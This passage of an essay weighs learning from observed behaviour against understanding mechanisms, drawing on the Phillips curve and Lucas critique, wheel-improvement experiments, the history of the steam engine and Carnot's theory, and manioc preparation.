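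People can sometimes work out part of a thing's mechanism from its behaviour if they already know a lot about how such things are made. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found them slightly biased. The physicist E. T. Jaynes later reasoned that a die maker would struggle to get the last cut exactly right, leaving the die a little too short or too long in one direction. From the frequencies he inferred that one of the dice was slightly short between the 3 and the 4. Anyone who still had the die could check this with callipers.

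Wentworth accepts that a model of behaviour can predict very well when there is plenty of data and the system does not change. But a record of past behaviour may not show that a change is coming. The trading funds that lost money in August 2007 could not tell from their own returns how many others held the same shares.

### A pattern that fails when people rely on it

Sometimes people change a pattern by acting on it. A well-known example is the Phillips curve. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that over almost a century, British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Other economists found a similar relationship between unemployment and inflation, and some concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

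A simple model shows what goes wrong. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that unemployment is 6% when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Prices that rise faster than expected make it more profitable to hire people whose wages were agreed earlier. If people have long expected inflation of 2%, the formula becomes

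unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation,

and this is the pattern that a statistician would find in the data. The government now tries to use it. For simplicity, people expect each year's inflation to be the same as last year's.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment by the old pattern | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
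| 3 | 10% | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 6% | 10% |

The policy works for one year. After that, people expect the higher inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, so the government has to keep raising inflation to get the same effect. When it gives up, unemployment rises to 10%. The 7 in the old pattern depended on the 2% inflation that people had come to expect, though it had looked like a constant.

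In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made the general point that a statistical relationship between economic quantities depends on how people make decisions, and people decide differently when the government changes its policy. So a model fitted under one policy is a poor guide to the effects of another. By then, several countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time. *Gears vs Behavior* recounts that Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted the breakdown, using simple models of what workers and employers would expect and do.

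This is a good but imperfect example of theory giving a warning. The price of oil quadrupled in 1973–74, which would have raised inflation and unemployment whatever governments had done. A model of individual decisions can also get those decisions wrong, and many of the models that economists built in response to Lucas left out the banking problems behind the 2008 crisis. Lucas accepted that the older models could forecast well over short periods. A central bank that has no plans to change its policy can reasonably use a black box to predict next quarter's inflation.

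### A wheel that got faster

Experimental evidence also supports the case for practice. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues had French students try to improve a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible settings. The wheel goes faster when the weights are near the hub, which makes it easier to spin, and when the top and right-hand weights are further out than the others, which gives it a push at the start.

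The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next person in the chain. The first students' final wheels took about 29 seconds on average to cover the metre, and the fifth students' took about 25. The best possible time was about 23 seconds, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement.

After their tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students got 4.6 right on average, and the fifth got 4.5. Apparently the students' understanding hadn't improved, even though the wheels had become faster.

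In another 14 chains, the students could also write a theory for the next person. This made no clear difference to speed. Most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a theory about keeping the weights near the hub mainly tried wheels of that kind. They then did better on test questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other. Theories about balance had the opposite effect.

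Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did rise along with speed. François Osiurak explains the different result in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. The original test offered three answers, "wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference", and "no difference" was always wrong. Students who assumed that each answer would be right about equally often would have lost around a third of the marks. His team wrote two longer tests without this option and included a control group who had never used the wheel. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports a later experiment in which understanding rose even when people received only partial or degraded information from those before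 them.

The misleading option was a flaw, but it may not explain the conflicting results. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. They used the original ten pairs of wheels without the "no difference" option, and test scores still had no relation to the speed of people's wheels. But the theories people wrote down improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories had faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test measures the wrong thing, because people had practised building wheels, not comparing them. Shanks and St John made much the same complaint about tests of the sugar factory.

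Even if understanding rises along with the wheel's speed, it may not be the cause, because people who inherit a good wheel may learn more from it. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, adds that Osiurak and his co-authors don't clearly define the kind of understanding they mean. She still thinks they are well ahead of their opponents, who deliberately leave open what goes on in people's minds when they copy.

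A good way to separate skill from understanding is to give people a task with nothing to understand. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, included such a task in an online experiment with 900 people. Some adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel. Others adjusted four sliders that gave the same payoffs, without knowing that a wheel was involved. For a third group, each setting had a payoff chosen at random, so there was no pattern to learn and people could improve only by keeping settings that happened to do well.

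The average payoff in this last group still rose, by about 1.3 pence per generation in the first experiment, where the maximum was 40 pence. So improvement doesn't require understanding. But people whose sliders followed the wheel's physics earned about 11 pence more per try than those with random payoffs, partly because people like to begin with symmetrical settings, which do well on the wheel. Saral and colleagues designed a second experiment to remove that advantage. The difference there was about 4 pence, and most of it came from the first three generations. People who could see the wheel did no better than people who had only the sliders.

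The results suggest that a rough idea of what matters is more useful early on, when there is a lot of room for improvement, than for the final adjustments. But all these experiments gave people a finished wheel to adjust. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes between optimising a design and adding a new natural effect to it. Over several centuries, violin makers changed the holes in the violin's body from circles to long f-shapes, which greatly increased the power of the sound. Small copying errors could account for this change if people preferred the louder violins. But adjusting a spear will never turn it into a bow, which stores energy in bent wood. Derex thinks that adding a new effect probably requires people to reason about causes.

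### Steam before thermodynamics

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, makes a much broader claim for practice in *Antifragile* (2012). He argues that people usually find useful technology by tinkering, and that academics explain it afterwards and take the credit. He compares this to lecturing birds on how to fly and then claiming to have taught them. One of his examples is a trader who did very well in "green lumber", which he thought was lumber painted green but is actually freshly cut wood. The trader was good at judging how buyers and sellers would behave, and he didn't need to know what he was trading to do that.

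The steam engine is the best historical test of Taleb's claim, because people built and improved steam engines for a long time before there was a very successful theory of them. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, built an engine to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and outside air pressure pushed the piston into the resulting vacuum. John Smeaton later tested one change after another and roughly doubled the design's efficiency.

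In the 1760s James Watt saw that Newcomen's steam engine wasted most of its steam by cooling and reheating the whole cylinder at every stroke. He added a separate container to condense the steam, so that the cylinder could stay hot. By common estimates, Newcomen's early engines turned about 0.5% of the energy in their coal into useful work, Watt's reached about 4.5% by the 1790s, and the best Cornish pumping engines reached about 17% in the 1830s.

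These advances in the steam engine owed almost nothing to thermodynamics, which did not exist yet, but they were not blind tinkering. Scientists had shown in the seventeenth century that air has weight and can push a piston into a vacuum, although historians disagree about how much of this Newcomen knew. Smeaton's work was optimisation in Derex's sense, but Watt had to work out where the heat was going, and he measured how much steam and heat his model engine used. He later said that the chemist Joseph Black's theory of heat had not suggested the separate condenser, but that Black's advice on reasoning and experiments had helped him greatly.

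The theory came in 1824, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked whether there is a limit to how much work an engine can get from heat. He assumed that heat was a fluid that can't be created or destroyed, and that it drives an engine by flowing from hot to cold, as falling water drives a mill. In fact, an engine uses up some of the heat by turning it into work. But Carnot still concluded correctly that no engine can do better than a *reversible* one, an ideal engine that could run backwards and undo everything it had done.

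To illustrate his argument, suppose a reversible engine takes 100 units of heat from a boiler and produces 21 units of work, and someone claims to have an engine that produces 30 units from the same amount of heat.

1. Run the better engine, and use 21 of its 30 units of work to drive the reversible engine backwards.
2. The reversible engine now returns 100 units of heat to the boiler, which replaces what the better engine took.
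3. There are 9 units of work left over, and the boiler is exactly as it was.

Carnot believed all the heat was back where it started, so the 9 units of work would have come from nothing, which is impossible. On the modern account, they come from the cold side, where the better engine releases 70 units of heat and the reversible engine removes 79. Together they would turn heat from the cold side into work with no other effect, so a ship could cross the ocean without fuel by cooling the water around it. This would conserve energy, but it would violate a separate principle, the second law of thermodynamics. Rudolf Clausius repaired Carnot's argument along these lines in 1850.

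The modern formula for the limit is

maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*c / *T*h,

where *T*h and *T*c are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides in kelvin, which count from absolute zero. For an engine that runs between boiling water at 373 kelvin and a room at 293, it gives 1 − 293/373, or about 21%.

Nobody could have worked this out from a record of engines, however complete. An engineer who knew that efficiency had risen from 0.5% to 4.5% in about eighty years could not tell whether the next engine would reach 50%. The formula also contains nothing about steam, so replacing steam with alcohol vapour or hot air can't raise the limit, but a hotter boiler can. With the boiler at 453 kelvin, the limit is 35%, which helps explain why the Cornish engineers did so well after moving to high-pressure, and therefore hotter, steam for practical reasons.

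The theory's most valuable result was probably the new questions it raised. If an engine can run backwards, for example, people can use it to move heat from a cold place to a warm one. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed heating buildings this way in 1852. To keep a room at 293 kelvin when it is 273 outside, an ideal machine delivers nearly 15 units of heat for each unit of work. An engineer who only wanted better mine pumps would have had little reason to look for such a machine.

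Later engineers also started from theory, the order that Taleb considers rare. Rudolf Diesel set out in the 1890s to build an engine on Carnot's principles. He had to abandon much of his original plan, but his engine of 1897 reached an efficiency of about 26%, well above any steam engine of the time. Radio is a clearer case, because James Clerk Maxwell's theory implied in the 1860s that electromagnetic waves could travel through space, and Heinrich Hertz first deliberately produced and detected them more than 20 years later.

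So Taleb is right about the first century of steam but not about what followed. At first, the weakest benefit of Carnot's theory was that it could be shared. Carnot wrote for general readers, but hardly anyone noticed his book until Émile Clapeyron put the argument into mathematical form in 1834, two years after Carnot's death.

Carnot and the doctors who believed acid cured scurvy both had false theories, but only the doctors' theory did harm. Carnot's conclusion depended mainly on the impossibility of getting work from nothing, so Clausius could replace the theory that heat is a fluid and keep the result. The doctors' confidence in limes depended on the false part of their theory.

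### When a recipe is enough

Some recipes are more reliable than their users' reasoning. Bitter manioc, a staple root, can release cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how families in the Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two days before baking it, though they can't explain the chemistry. A cook who only boiled the root would remove the bitter taste and wouldn't fall ill straight away, but she might poison herself over several years. She would be safer following the whole recipe than dropping every step she couldn't justify.

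The recipe is enough as long as people follow it and grow the same root in the same place. Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries without the full method of preparing it, and some communities there still suffer from chronic cyanide poisoning. Chemists who know about the cyanide can test whether a shorter method is safe, or breed roots that contain less cyanide.

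Developing a theory also takes time and money, and Wentworth compares a model of a system's parts to a capital investment. A theory that takes 1,000 hours to work out and saves 10 hours on each new problem breaks even after 100 problems. An engineer who has to design wheels for many slopes and weights would do better to learn the physics, but someone with a single wheel to adjust should keep trying settings.

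Frequent testing can replace theory to some extent. In the 1860s, the navy could have found out that lime juice was weak against scurvy without knowing about vitamin C. Repeating Lind's trial with a few sick sailors, some lemons and some limes would have taken about a week. A black box is therefore much safer where failures show up quickly and do little damage, as with a program that recommends films, than where they take years to appear or happen all at once.

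But people have to know when to test again. The navy changed its supplier, its fruit and its method of bottling. Without some idea of why the juice worked, nobody could tell which of these changes called for a new trial, and the people in charge thought none of them did.
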